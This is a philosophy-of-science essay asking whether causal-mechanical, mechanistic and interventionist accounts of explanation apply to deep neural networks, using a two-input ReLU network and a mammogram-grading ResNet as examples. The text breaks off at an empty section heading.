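# Whether causal and mechanistic accounts of scientific explanation apply to deep neural networks

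## What a neural network is and what causal explanation requires

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by a long series of multiplications and additions. Such networks read mammograms, recognise faces and write text, and the people who depend on them often want to know why a network gave a particular output. Philosophers of science have worked since the 1940s on what a good answer to a why-question must contain, and many hold that it must cite causes. They disagree about whether a network's output has a causal explanation. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that traditional accounts of scientific explanation, including causal ones, apply to networks as they would to any other phenomenon. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, holds that a network is an abstract mathematical object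 and that, strictly speaking, nobody can talk of causes inside it. Erasmus and colleagues also report the philosopher Andrés Páez's view that traditional explanations of opaque networks are impossible and that researchers should seek understanding by other means.

This disagreement is partly about causation and partly about what "network" refers to. A very small network is enough to illustrate the second part.

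### A network with two inputs

A neural network consists of simple units, called artificial neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron takes the numbers produced by the previous layer, multiplies each one by a number called a weight, adds up the products (usually together with a constant) and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation, which changes with the network's input while the weights stay the same. A deep network has several layers between input and output.

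Here is a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, a middle layer of two neurons, h1 and h2, and a single output, y:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves all others unchanged. The weights into h1 are 1 and −1, the weights into h2 are −1 and 1, and both weights into y are 1. Input (3, 1) gives h1 = ReLU(2) = 2, h2 = ReLU(−2) = 0 and y = 2. Input (1, 3) gives h1 = 0, h2 = 2 and again y = 2. When the inputs are equal, h1, h2 and y are all 0. The output is always the distance between the two inputs, |x1 − x2|.

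Six weights are easy to write by hand, but in practice a training procedure finds them. In the textbook set-up that Buijsman describes, a data set pairs inputs with the desired outputs, and a learning algorithm searches for a mapping from inputs to outputs that minimises the error on those pairs. The usual algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, uses a few examples to calculate how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this with new examples. Nobody picks the individual weights of a large network, which can number in the billions, or knows beforehand what its middle neurons will respond to. An engineer can read every weight and still not know why the network mistook a benign lump for a tumour.

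### Three things that people call "the network"

The first candidate is the input-output function, which is just the pairing of each input with its output. The small network's function pairs both (3, 1) and (1, 3) with 2, and the formula |x1 − x2| describes it completely. The function has no steps and no location in time or space.

People also use the word for the program with its stored weights. Many programs compute the same function. If we double the four weights into the middle layer and halve the two weights into the output, input (3, 1) gives h1 = 4 instead of 2, with h2 = 0 and y = 2. The output stays the same for every input, but the activations change. So the claim that h1 was 2 is about a program, because the function alone doesn't determine h1.

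Finally, a run is one execution of the program on a particular machine at a particular time. For example, someone types 3 and 1 into a laptop on Tuesday morning, transistors switch, and the screen shows 2. A run takes time, draws current, and leaves a physical trace in the chip's voltages and charges. If a memory cell fails and the screen shows 7, the run has gone wrong, but the function still pairs (3, 1) with 2 and the program still contains no error. Buijsman stresses that the machine's answers match those of the abstract system only as long as the code has no bugs and the hardware works properly.

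Philosophers of software make finer distinctions than these three senses. Giuseppe Primiero's scheme, which Buijsman adopts, begins with the programmer's intention and descends through the algorithm, the programming language and the machine code to electrical charges in the hardware. Three senses are enough for most purposes, because they already separate questions that sound alike but may need different answers: why swapping the inputs leaves the output unchanged, why h2 is 0 for the input (3, 1), and why the laptop showed 2 on Tuesday.

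### What an explanation has to do

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and whatever explains it the explanans. The modern use of both words goes back to a 1948 paper by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* takes as the start of the current debate. An explanandum can be a particular event, such as an oar looking bent in the water on one occasion, or a regularity, such as light obeying the law of refraction. An explanans has to do more than describe something accurately, since a field guide can describe a bird perfectly without explaining anything about it.

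Hempel and Oppenheim proposed that an explanation is an argument. Its premises must be true, at least one must be a law of nature that the argument needs, and the statement of what is being explained must follow logically from them. For example, Newton's laws, together with the present position and velocity of Mars and the masses of Mars and the sun, imply the planet's later position, and so explain it on this model.

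The deductive-nomological model counts some arguments as explanations when they explain nothing. From the height of a flagpole, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, one can derive the length of the shadow. One can also derive the height from the length of the shadow, the angle and the same laws. Both arguments meet all the model's conditions, but only the first is an explanation, because the pole's height does not depend on its shadow. Wesley Salmon added a different sort of case. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to become pregnant, and John Jones takes them, so it follows that he will not become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason.

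The natural diagnosis is that an explanation must cite causes. The pole causes the shadow, while the pills have no relevant effect on Jones. But this diagnosis is only as good as the account of causation behind it, and philosophers disagree about which account is right.

### Salmon and Dowe: processes that carry something

On Salmon's causal-mechanical account, we explain an event by tracing at least some of the physical processes and interactions that lead up to it. If the event has inner workings, the explanation also describes the processes and interactions that make it up. For example, to explain a collision between two billiard balls, we trace the path of each ball to the point where they meet.

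The account needs a way to tell causal processes from things that merely look like them. Salmon (1994), in *Causality without Counterfactuals*, restates his original test. A process is anything that keeps some characteristic constant over time, so shadows count as well as balls. A mark is a change to such a characteristic, made at a single place where two processes cross. A process transmits a mark if the mark remains at every later point without further interaction to maintain it. A causal process is one that *can* transmit a mark, whether or not it ever does. A causal interaction is a crossing at which both processes change in ways that last beyond it. Two light waves that pass through each other do not qualify, because each continues unchanged afterwards.

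Salmon distinguishes causal processes, which carry a change along with them, from pseudo-processes, which do not. A scuffed baseball stays scuffed as it travels, but a car's shadow that is distorted by a roadside signpost regains its shape once past it. Salmon's favourite illustration is a rotating spotlight in the middle of a round building. The beam is a causal process because a red filter placed in it turns the pulse of light red all the way to the wall. The spot on the wall is a pseudo-process because a filter held against the wall turns it red only there, and it becomes white again as it moves on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* explains how the distinction is used in physics. With a strong lamp and a distant enough wall, the spot can move faster than light without violating relativity, because the speed limit applies only to causal processes.

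The philosopher Nancy Cartwright showed that a spot of light can appear to pass the test. Suppose someone fits a red lens to the lamp an instant before the filter at the wall turns the spot red. The spot turns red at the wall and stays red without further intervention there, so it appears to transmit a mark. To exclude this case, Salmon had to add that a spot counts only if it would have stayed white had nobody marked it. This made his account depend on what would have happened, although he wanted causation to depend only on what actually happens.

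Phil Dowe proposed a solution, and Salmon accepted most of it. A conserved quantity is one whose total stays constant under the laws of physics, such as momentum, electric charge or mass-energy. *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects* defines a causal process as the path through space and time of an object that possesses a conserved quantity, and a causal interaction as a crossing of such paths where the objects exchange a conserved quantity. A rock flying toward a window has momentum, and it transfers some of that momentum to the glass when it hits. A shadow has a shape, a position and a speed, but it is not a causal process because it has no momentum or energy.

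Salmon and Dowe never fully agreed on how to define a causal process. Salmon objected that energy is present at every point the moving spot touches, but each patch of wall receives it from the lamp, and nothing carries it along the wall. He therefore required a causal process to *transmit* a nonzero amount of a quantity such as energy, meaning that the process has the quantity at every stage of its path without any interaction along the way that adds to it or reduces it. In 1994 he also required the quantity to be invariant, or the same for observers in every state of motion. In *Causality and explanation* (1997), he dropped that requirement and asked only that the quantity be conserved. Dowe's *Causality and Conserved Quantities* instead requires an object to possess the quantity, rather than transmit it. On Dowe's view, the energy belongs to the patches of wall, and a series of different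 patches is not a single moving object.

Christopher Hitchcock raised the serious objection that neither version gives a way to tell which features of a process matter. A cue stick gives the cue ball momentum and leaves a smudge of chalk on it, and the ball carries both to the next collision. Only the momentum explains where the balls go afterwards, but the smudge passes Salmon's original test for a mark just as well, and momentum is only one of several conserved quantities that a rolling ball carries. Salmon conceded the point and proposed adding facts about statistical relevance, meaning which features affect the probability of the outcome, but the proposal remained a sketch.

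Size is a further difficulty. A mole of gas contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules, and nobody can follow the collisions of each. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even a complete record would omit the fact that a vast number of other molecular paths would have led to the same final pressure. That fact seems to be part of why the gas reached that pressure.

### The new mechanists: parts that do things

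Another group of philosophers started from explanations in laboratory biology and extended their account to other sciences. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a set-up to an end state. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do, usually named by verbs such as "bind", "diffuse" and "unwind". On their account, to explain a phenomenon is to describe the mechanism that produces it.

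Their leading example is the chemical signal between two nerve cells. The first cell releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across the narrow gap between the cells, bind to receptors on the second cell and so change the voltage across its membrane. This process depends on organisation. The cells must be close enough for the molecules to diffuse across the gap, the receptor must have the right shape and charge to bind them, and the steps must happen in the right order. Machamer and colleagues also require a mechanism to be regular, meaning that it works in the same way always or for the most part.

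They also ask for what they call productive continuity. When a mechanism is written as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and an activity that nobody can specify leaves a gap in the explanation. Here they disagree with Salmon. They allow that some basic interactions in physics may be nothing more than exchanges of conserved quantities. But a biologist who knows how a receptor binds a molecule knows more than that the two exchanged momentum, and Salmon's account leaves out the rest. On their view, "cause" is a general word that stands in for more specific ones such as push, scrape, burn and dissolve.

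They confined their claims to neurobiology and molecular biology. They suspected that their analysis applied more widely, but left open whether it covered cognitive and social mechanisms. Later writers have made broader claims. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes two questions that a mechanism can answer. One is how children come to be able to recall episodes from their lives, which calls for a history. The other is how people store such memories, which calls for an account of working parts. The encyclopedia also contrasts a mechanism with a heap. The mass of a sandpile is the sum of the masses of its grains, and any two grains can be swapped without consequence, which is not true of the parts of a clock.

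Philosophers still disagree about how much structure a mechanism needs. Many new mechanists deny that mechanisms must resemble machines or have parts in neatly separate places. Hochstein's *Mechanistic Mayhem* illustrates the problem with a flowing liquid, whose molecules produce the flow but could be swapped with one another without changing it. A definition of mechanism strict enough to exclude the liquid may also exclude a great deal else, while one loose enough to include it may include everything.

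Mechanists also don't share a theory of causation. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some use Salmon's account of the causal links inside a mechanism, and some take activities as basic. Others use James Woodward's account, which is based on experiments. Two philosophers who both call an explanation mechanistic may therefore disagree about what would make it correct.

### Woodward: what would change if

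Woodward's interventionism takes causes to be handles. If X causes Y, then changing X in the right way is a means of changing Y. A falling barometer is a reliable sign of a storm, since low air pressure brings about both, but nobody can raise a storm by pushing the needle down. Much depends on the phrase "in the right way", and in a 2003 book Woodward spelled it out in four conditions, which Buijsman quotes in full. Let X be the supposed cause, Y the supposed effect, and I the manipulation. Then I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if:

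1. I causes X.
2. I acts as a switch for the other causes of X, so that at certain settings of I the value of X depends on I alone.
3. Any causal route from I to Y passes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of every variable that causes Y by a route that does not pass through X.

In the barometer case, X is the reading and Y is the storm. Someone who grips the needle changes the reading, which satisfies the first condition. As long as they hold it, air pressure no longer moves the needle, which satisfies the second. Woodward's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation and Manipulability*, gives cases that show why the other two conditions are needed. A doctor gives patients a useless drug, and they recover because they expect to. Giving the drug changed both whether they swallowed it and whether they recovered, but they did not recover because they swallowed it, so the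 third condition fails. Or suppose an experimenter checks the air pressure and sets the needle low whenever the pressure is low. The experimenter acts freely, but storms will reliably follow low settings even though the needle does not cause them. The fourth condition excludes this way of setting the needle, but choosing the settings with a randomising device would satisfy it.

The entry also gives a later, slightly different version of the four conditions. It requires that the intervention I not be caused by anything that affects Y by another route, and that I leave the other causes of Y unchanged. Both versions are meant to ensure that an intervention is surgical, meaning that it can affect the outcome only through the variable it alters.

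On the interventionist account, X causes Y, in given background circumstances, if some intervention on X would change Y. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes this precisely from correlation. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of a storm given that one *observes* the barometer reading x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is its probability given that an intervention *sets* the reading to x. P(Y | X = x) differs from P(Y), the overall probability of a storm, but P(Y | do(X = x)) equals P(Y) because setting the reading doesn't affect the weather. Pearl and others work out such claims using causal models, which are sets of variables, each with a function that determines its value from the values of others.

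An interventionist explanation describes a pattern of counterfactual dependence, showing how the explanandum would have been different if the factors in the explanans had been different. It need not trace a process through space. For example, it can use the volume and temperature of a gas as variables without tracking the molecules.

Critics have objected that interventionism is circular, because its definition of an intervention already uses the word "cause". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this objection in part, since interventionism does not reduce causation to something else. But one can check whether I is an intervention on X without already knowing whether X causes Y. The check requires knowing about the causes of I and about routes from I to Y that avoid X. If it also required knowing whether X causes Y, nobody could find that out by experiment. Interventionism also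 does not depend on humans being able to intervene. The moon's gravity causes the tides, although nobody can move the moon, because the tides would change if something moved it.

An intervention must be possible in some sense, but it is hard to say how strong that sense should be. On one reading, an intervention simply sets a variable to a new value, and how this is done does not matter. On a stricter reading, the intervention must be possible in some substantial sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the best sense is conceptual or mathematical coherence, which means that a well-founded theory must describe the change consistently and determine what would follow from it. Requiring physical possibility would be too strict.

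Woodward and the process theorists disagree even about ordinary cases. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, Woodward counts the failure as a cause of the death, because the plant would have lived had the gardener watered it. Salmon and Dowe cannot, because no process connects a watering that never happened to the plant's death. Dowe calls such cases "quasi-causation" and accepts that holding someone's head under water is only a quasi-cause of drowning, because it keeps oxygen from arriving. He argues that causation and quasi-causation play the same role in explanation, evidence and planning, so people have no practical reason to tell them apart. This is a fair defence of the theory as metaphysics, but in making it Dowe concedes that something other than a connecting process can explain an event.

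### Explanations in the world and explanations on paper

Salmon's *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)* distinguishes three conceptions of explanation. On the epistemic conception, which Hempel's arguments exemplify, an explanation shows that the event was to be expected. On the modal conception, it shows that the event had to happen. On the ontic conception, which Salmon favours, it fits the event into causal or lawful patterns that exist in the objective world.

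Some new mechanists go further and identify the explanation with the mechanism itself. On this strong version of the ontic conception, explanations exist whether or not anyone states them. Hochstein illustrates this with two examples, one from Craver and one from Craver and David Kaplan. In the first, the cut brake line and the drunken driver explain a car crash. In the second, global warming explains the rising sea, because the warming itself raises the water and talking about it does not.

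William Bechtel, himself a mechanist, objects that "mechanisms do not explain themselves". People explain, and their explanations can be good or bad, right or wrong, which a severed brake line cannot be. Defenders of the ontic conception answer that the only way to judge someone's explanation is by whether it picks out the right mechanism in the world. Both points seem correct, and they are compatible if we distinguish what Craver calls an explanatory text from an explanation in the ontic sense. An explanatory text is the explanation someone gives in sentences, diagrams or equations, and the ontic explanation is whatever that text is about.

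Erasmus and colleagues state that they are concerned with explanatory texts. They point out that, on the strong ontic view, every network has an explanation simply because the network exists. They think this achieves little, since it is not what people who call for explainable artificial intelligence are asking for.

Only a text can be true or false, so factivity, the requirement that the statements in an explanation be true, applies only to explanations in the sense of texts. Hempel and Oppenheim already included it among their conditions. Correct predictions are not enough to satisfy it. Suppose someone explains the output of the small network for the input (3, 1) by saying that the network always returns x1 − x2. This correctly predicts the output, 2. But for the input (1, 3) the network also returns 2, while x1 − x2 is −2, so the statement is false. Under factivity it therefore explains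 neither output, even though it predicts the first correctly.

An explanation can leave things out without violating factivity. An account of a billiard shot is not false for omitting the colour of the balls. Idealisation is harder to judge because an idealised account includes claims that are not strictly true. Salmon gives the example of a bullet travelling from gun to victim. Strictly by the definition, the bullet is not a single process that transmits its momentum, because it constantly exchanges tiny amounts with the air. Salmon advises ignoring exchanges too small to matter, and says the threshold depends on the science and the question at hand. A strict reading of factivity would rule out the resulting account and much of physics, so anyone who makes truth a condition of explanation also has to say how close to the truth an explanation must be.

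## The case that both accounts apply to networks as they stand

Erasmus and colleagues argue that a network with millions of weights is just as explainable as one with six. Its size only makes the explanation harder to understand. Many people who write about artificial intelligence assume instead that the most accurate systems are the least explainable, because harder tasks need more complex networks and complex networks are harder to explain. Some add that nobody can judge whether to trust a system without an explanation of what it does, which implies that the more accurate a system is, the less anyone can tell whether it deserves trust. Erasmus and colleagues find this conclusion odd, since accuracy ought to count in a system's favour, and they blame it on a confusion between explaining something and understanding it.

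### The indefeasibility thesis

Their central claim, which they call the indefeasibility thesis, is that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon less explainable. Defeating an explanation here means turning it into something that is no longer an explanation. They defend the thesis one account at a time.

Hempel's deductive account is the easiest case. Suppose a law about magnets, together with the fact that someone has brought a magnet near a steel bearing, implies that the bearing will move. If we replace that law with a long list of more detailed laws about magnetic force, friction and motion, which jointly imply it, the explanation gets longer. But the conclusion still follows, and on Hempel's account that is what matters.

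Suppose that causal processes and interactions together bring about some outcome, and closer study finds further processes and interactions that contributed to it. The longer account is harder to follow, but it still cites the processes and interactions that led to the outcome, which is all that Salmon requires of an explanation. The same reasoning applies to new mechanism. An account of protein synthesis that names more molecules and reactions still describes a mechanism, even if chance events occur among the parts.

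Erasmus and colleagues accept that, under their thesis, some very poor explanations still count as explanations. Suppose someone says that a spoonful of salt dissolved because all salt dissolves, and adds that a magician had hexed this salt and that hexed salt dissolves too. They grant that the hex makes the explanation markedly worse, but they still count it as an explanation. They treat understanding as a separate matter. Understanding requires an explanation plus something about the person who has it, such as the ability to grasp it, so an engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist does not.

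They use "interpretation" to mean any process that makes an explanation more understandable. One way to do this is to explain fewer cases. They imagine a network that has learned to return the absolute value of its input. For positive inputs, the simpler rule "it returns the input" is enough. Limiting the inputs also makes the rule "it returns x1 − x2" true of the small network, since the rule holds whenever x1 is at least as large as x2. A local explanation like this can therefore satisfy factivity, as long as whoever gives it also states its limits.

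### A network that grades mammograms

Their worked example is a system that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to grade the density of breast tissue. Dense tissue is a marker of cancer risk and makes mammograms less sensitive. Dontchos, Cavallo-Hom and colleagues (2022) point out in *Impact of a Deep Learning Model for Predicting Mammographic Breast Density* that radiologists also differ widely in how they grade it.

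Lehman, Yala and colleagues described the system in *Mammographic breast density assessment using deep learning* (2019). They trained it on 41,479 mammograms from 27,684 women, using the grade that an experienced radiologist had originally given each image on a standard four-category scale (fatty, scattered, heterogeneous or dense), and tested it on 8,677 other mammograms. According to Erasmus and colleagues, the network agreed with the experts on 77% of the test images, and on 87% when the only choice was between dense and non-dense. In routine use at the hospital, where eight radiologists reviewed 10,763 mammograms, the figures rose to 90% and 94%. Lehman told Radiology Today (2018) that the system supplied a grade which the radiologists then accepted or rejected, so some of the rise may have come from radiologists going along with the grade they were shown.

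The network is a ResNet-18, a standard design for classifying images. Seventeen of its 18 layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer moves small grids of weights across the image and, at each position, multiplies the numbers under the grid by the weights and adds up the results. The last layer turns the output of the others into a score for each category, and the system normally picks the category with the highest score.

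Erasmus and colleagues then describe how each account would explain the grade given to a particular image. On Hempel's deductive account, the explanation lists the pixel values, every weight and connection, and the rule that the network selects the most probable category, and the grade follows from these. On Salmon's account, the explanation cites causal processes and interactions. Erasmus and colleagues count the input of the image and the convolutional operations of each layer as causal processes, and the signals that pass between nodes (their word for artificial neurons) and layers as causal interactions.

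Erasmus and colleagues give a new mechanist explanation of a network in which the entities are nodes and layers, and the activities are signalling, input and output. The start conditions are the input data and the network's configuration, and the end conditions are the output and the thresholds for classification. Some networks feed activations back into earlier layers, but one can redraw these as a longer one-way series of steps. Erasmus and colleagues think networks are simpler to explain than the nerve cells mechanists usually study, because artificial neurons have no chemistry to account for.

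These short outlines face a problem that Woodward raised for Salmon in 1989 in *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation*. Woodward considers the statement that a gas consists of molecules that collide according to Newton's laws and somehow produce its behaviour. He calls this trivial and denies that it explains anything. Textbooks instead make general assumptions about how the molecules' velocities are distributed and derive the gas's behaviour from those. The statement that an image passed through 18 layers of nodes and came out as "dense" is much closer to the trivial account than to the textbook one. Erasmus and colleagues could fill in the outline with every weight and activation, and the indefeasibility thesis would protect the result, but not the outline itself, which may be too thin to be an explanation.

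### An objection from unification

Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, agrees that the thesis holds for the accounts that Erasmus and colleagues discuss but points out that they left out an influential one, Philip Kitcher's unificationism. On this account, science explains by deriving many facts from a few reused patterns of argument. For example, a single pattern based on Newton's laws yields the orbits of planets, the paths of cannonballs and the tides when different masses, positions and velocities are filled in. A set of patterns unifies better if it covers more phenomena, needs fewer patterns and places stricter limits on what can be filled in to each one.

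The mammogram network does badly by this standard. Its blanks accept only pixel values, which is strict enough, but the premises include every weight in the network, and all the conclusions are about images of breasts. Prasetya concludes that complexity does count against explanation on this account, and that neural networks are not explainable in the unificationist sense.

Erasmus and Brunet (2022) reply in *Interpretability and Unification* that Kitcher's explanations are deductive arguments, and that a deductive argument from a less unifying set is still an explanation, even if it advances understanding less. They also say that unificationism is a standard for whole theories, and that research on neural networks unifies a good deal. For instance, gradient descent applies to many different systems, and the ResNet-18 design can also sort everyday photographs into more than 1,000 categories.

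The second reply is fair, because Prasetya treats the weights of one network as if they were a theory. The first has a problem. Kitcher rejects the derivation of a flagpole's height from its shadow as an explanation because it belongs to a less unifying set of arguments. If belonging to such a set is enough, the derivation becomes an explanation again. Erasmus and Brunet could accept it as another bad explanation, like the one about hexed salt, but then calling a network explainable would mean very little. Both sides agree that "In what sense are AI systems explainable?" is a better question than whether they are explainable at all.

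### From complexity to accuracy

Even if the indefeasibility thesis is true, it applies only where a mechanism or causal process already exists. Erasmus and colleagues state this condition when they write that, "granted some existing mechanism or process", added complexity does not destroy it. Whether a network contains either has to be shown separately. Anyone can follow the arithmetic of the network with six weights, for example, but whether its output has a causal explanation is just as controversial as it is for a ResNet-18. Buijsman objects that a network is the wrong kind of thing to contain causes, whatever its size.

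The strong ontic conception would have given Erasmus and colleagues a mechanism without further argument, but they reject it as irrelevant to calls for explainable systems. Wright and van Eck (2018), in *Ontic Explanation Is either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both*, quote Craver's remark that explanations in this sense cannot be right or wrong, good or bad: "They just are." Erasmus and colleagues do keep one of Craver's requirements, that an explanatory text must map accurately onto the world.

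*The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation* (Craver, 2014) illustrates that requirement with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe how the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane changes. A lecturer can use the equations to explain a nerve impulse, but the movement of sodium and potassium ions, not the equations, produces the impulse. A list of weights and activations looks a lot like the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. To causally explain a mammogram's grade, the list must describe what produced the grade, as an account of the ions does for the impulse.

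### Stopping at the architecture

Erasmus and colleagues say that one can describe a network's mechanism as a single step from input to output, as nodes, connections and signals, or as the electrical circuits of the machine. They justify their preference for the middle level with Machamer and colleagues' idea that descriptions of mechanisms "bottom out" in components that a field regards as fundamental or unproblematic. Molecular neurobiologists, for example, usually stop at molecules and ions and leave the quantum physics of chemical bonds to others. Erasmus and colleagues argue that people who study networks can likewise take the hardware for granted and stop at the architecture, at least until there is some sign that a classification depends on something lower down, such as a faulty memory cell.

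This is sensible advice about where to stop, but it assumes that nodes and circuits are levels of the same mechanism. For Machamer and colleagues, levels are related as wholes and parts. Ions are parts of the mechanism that changes a cell's voltage, and that mechanism is part of the one by which nerve cells signal to each other. A biologist who stops at ions doesn't explain what they consist of, but the ions still exist. Circuits are not parts of nodes. On an ordinary chip, the same multiplying circuits work on one node and then another, with the activations stored in memory in between, so no region of the chip is a particular node.

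That makes it doubtful that nodes can be entities in the usual sense. Kaiser writes in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms* that most new mechanists take a mechanism's entities to be material objects, such as neurotransmitters, muscle fibres and genes. Erasmus and colleagues don't argue that a node is a material object. Some later mechanists, however, have defended mechanisms with more abstract parts.

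The single step from input to output is even harder to accept as a mechanism. Machamer and colleagues want a complete description to have no gaps between start and finish, and this description leaves out everything in between. They also avoid the words "input" and "output". Most of what matters at the start, such as the shape and position of the parts, belongs to the mechanism and is not fed into it, and there may be nothing that comes out at the end. Erasmus and colleagues are closer to this view when they count the network's configuration among its start conditions.

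Machamer and colleagues note that a biologist can write an algorithm that represents how the order of bases in DNA fixes the order of amino acids in a protein. When the algorithm is written in a programming language and put on a machine, they say, it becomes "an actual mechanism of a very different kind". This suggests that a run of a network is a mechanism, and that the grade a hospital computer gives to a particular mammogram has a mechanistic explanation. But the entities in that explanation would most naturally be the parts of the computer, which Erasmus and colleagues wanted to take for granted.

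### Which are the processes and which the interactions?

A more basic problem with the causal-mechanical outline is that Erasmus and colleagues seem to treat as processes what Salmon defines as interactions, and vice versa.

Erasmus and colleagues' general illustration of a causal interaction, noise cancellation, has a similar fault. Two sound waves interfere, but ordinary sound waves go on unchanged afterwards, like the crossing light waves that Salmon excludes from causal interactions. Salmon names sound waves, light pulses and moving particles as paradigm examples of processes, and a signal that travels intact from one place to another belongs with these. Yet they classify the signals between nodes as interactions and the convolutions as processes, although a convolution combines several signals into something different.

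The obvious repair is to swap the two labels. In the small network with the input (3, 1), signals with the values 3 and 1 travel to h1 and meet there, and a signal with the value 2 leaves for y. After the swap, the signals are the causal processes, and each neuron's calculation is a causal interaction. The argument for the indefeasibility thesis doesn't depend on the original labels, so Erasmus and colleagues could accept the swap without weakening that argument.

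They would have to update their version of Salmon's theory, however. They use his 1984 mark theory, which requires both processes to continue in changed form after an interaction, but at h1 two signals go in and only one comes out. Salmon later admitted that he had not known how to handle such mergers, as when an atom absorbs a photon or a snake eats a mouse. He had the same trouble with one process splitting in two, which also happens in the network because the value of x1 goes to both h1 and h2. The repair works best with Dowe's conserved quantity theory, which can handle both cases because it requires only an exchange of a conserved quantity.

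But activations are not conserved. In the example, the inputs add up to 4 and the middle layer's activations add up to 2, or to 4 in the version with doubled and halved weights. No law of physics fixes these totals. The conserved quantities in a computer are ones like energy and electric charge, so the signals in the repaired account have to be electrical. Erasmus and colleagues, however, describe a signal as typically an approximation of a real number. A number has no energy or charge, so it cannot be a causal process for either Salmon or Dowe.

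An electrical signal may also not be a single causal process. Salmon's original theory required a causal process to continue without outside help, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses electric currents as a counterexample because a current keeps moving only while a field drives it. In his later theory, however, Salmon lets the purpose of the inquiry decide whether to treat something as one process or as a network of many. A geophysicist can treat a comet hitting the earth as a meeting of two processes, while someone who studies television displays may want to follow individual electrons. By the same reasoning, an engineer could treat a pulse on a wire as one process.

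A signal that passes through a series of transistors is a harder case. Each transistor draws fresh energy from the power supply, much as each patch of wall under Salmon's moving spot of light receives its energy from the lamp. It is safer to treat the signal's path from one node to the next as a chain of many short processes and interactions. The run then has a causal-mechanical explanation, but only in terms of the hardware. To explain the run in terms of nodes and layers, Erasmus and colleagues would have to show how activations correspond to events in that chain. Without such a link, it is easy to see why Páez rejects their causal description as mere analogy.

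They come closest to providing one when they cite Homer Jacobson, who showed in 1959 how to simplify circuit diagrams into networks of nodes and connections, and suggest that the same could in principle be done for any neural network. This is plausible for a chip with a separate circuit for each artificial neuron, because each node in the simplified diagram would stand for a definite piece of hardware. But if a chip uses the same circuits for thousands of nodes in turn, the simplified diagram depicts the chip and would fit any other program that runs on it.

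## The case that causal talk about networks is only analogy

Páez (2024) thinks that Erasmus and colleagues describe arithmetic in causal terms. In *Axe the X in XAI*, he examines each account of explanation that they apply to networks and argues that none of them fits. He wants to drop the word "explainable" from "explainable AI" (XAI). He released the text as a preprint in March 2024, and it is now chapter 7 of Durán and Pozzi's collection *Philosophy of Science for Machine Learning* (2026).

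### The dilemma

Páez argues that the claim that networks are scientifically explainable is either trivial or false. If an explanation is the causes, entities or states that actually produced an output, whether or not anyone knows what they were, then the claim is trivial, because something produced every output. If an explanation is instead a text that truthfully describes where the output came from, then the claim means that someone can always supply such a text, which Páez argues is false.

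Erasmus and colleagues can accept that the first claim is trivial. They reject the strong ontic conception for much the same reason, and they say that by explanations they mean texts. So the dispute is about whether anyone can supply a true text. Páez accepts that a true description of each network exists, but he says humans will never reach it. He places it in "Popper's World 3", the philosopher Karl Popper's name for a realm of theories, proofs and other contents of thought that exist whether or not anyone has them in mind. He therefore has to show that the causal texts people write about networks are untrue and that the true text is out of reach, and he argues the first point much better than the second.

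Páez also thinks that even if the accounts Erasmus and colleagues use applied to neural networks, they could not explain the whole function that a trained network computes. He says they explain only individual facts or events, such as the grade a network gives one mammogram. This is true of Hempel and Oppenheim's account, since they wrote in 1948 that they had no solution to the problem of explaining laws, but it is not true of new mechanism. Machamer and colleagues define mechanisms by the regular changes they produce, and a neurobiologist usually wants to know how nerve cells signal in general.

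### Numbers and marks

Páez's argument against the causal-mechanical account takes only a paragraph or two in his text. Step by step, it runs as follows:

1. A causal-mechanical explanation cites causal processes, which transmit marks, and causal interactions, which modify those processes.
2. What passes between the nodes of a network is numbers, and each node applies a function to their weighted sum.
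3. Numbers are not physical quantities, so they transmit no marks.
4. A description of nodes that send each other signals therefore cites no causal processes or interactions. It is an analogy, drawn from biological neurons and synapses.
5. An analogy does not represent its target truthfully, so it violates factivity and is not a scientific explanation.

Step 1 is Salmon's theory. Erasmus and colleagues can hardly dispute step 2, since they themselves describe signals as approximations of real numbers.

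Step 3 is true of the program, even though activations can look as though they transmit marks. In the small network with two inputs, (3, 1) makes both h1 and y equal to 2. If someone changes h1 to 5, y also becomes 5, so the change seems to have travelled from h1 to y. But Salmon requires a mark to be present at every point between where it begins and where it shows up, and the program has no such points. It has a line for h1 and a line for y, with no stretch of space or time between them.

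Step 4 leaves out the possibility that talk about nodes is an abstract description of the hardware. Páez treats such talk as either a literal account of numbers acting on one another or an analogy. But someone who says that a pocket calculator added 2 and 3 is describing a physical event in terms of what it computed, not drawing an analogy with a human clerk. Páez accepts that electronic circuits contain genuine causal processes, but he denies that anyone could match those processes to the network's operations, and he cites Durán's argument that each run uses different physical parts. Step 4 depends on these two claims about hardware, because without them an account in terms of nodes might be literally true of the chip.

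Step 5 gives the wrong reason for its conclusion. Some analogies are accurate within limits, and an artificial neuron resembles a nerve cell in combining many inputs into one output. Erasmus and colleagues could also leave out the biology and write that h1 is 2 because x1 − x2 is 2 and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. This text contains no analogy and nothing false, so it satisfies factivity, but it lacks a causal process in Salmon's sense. Páez would do better to grant that the text is true and deny that it is causal.

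### Mechanisms without a location

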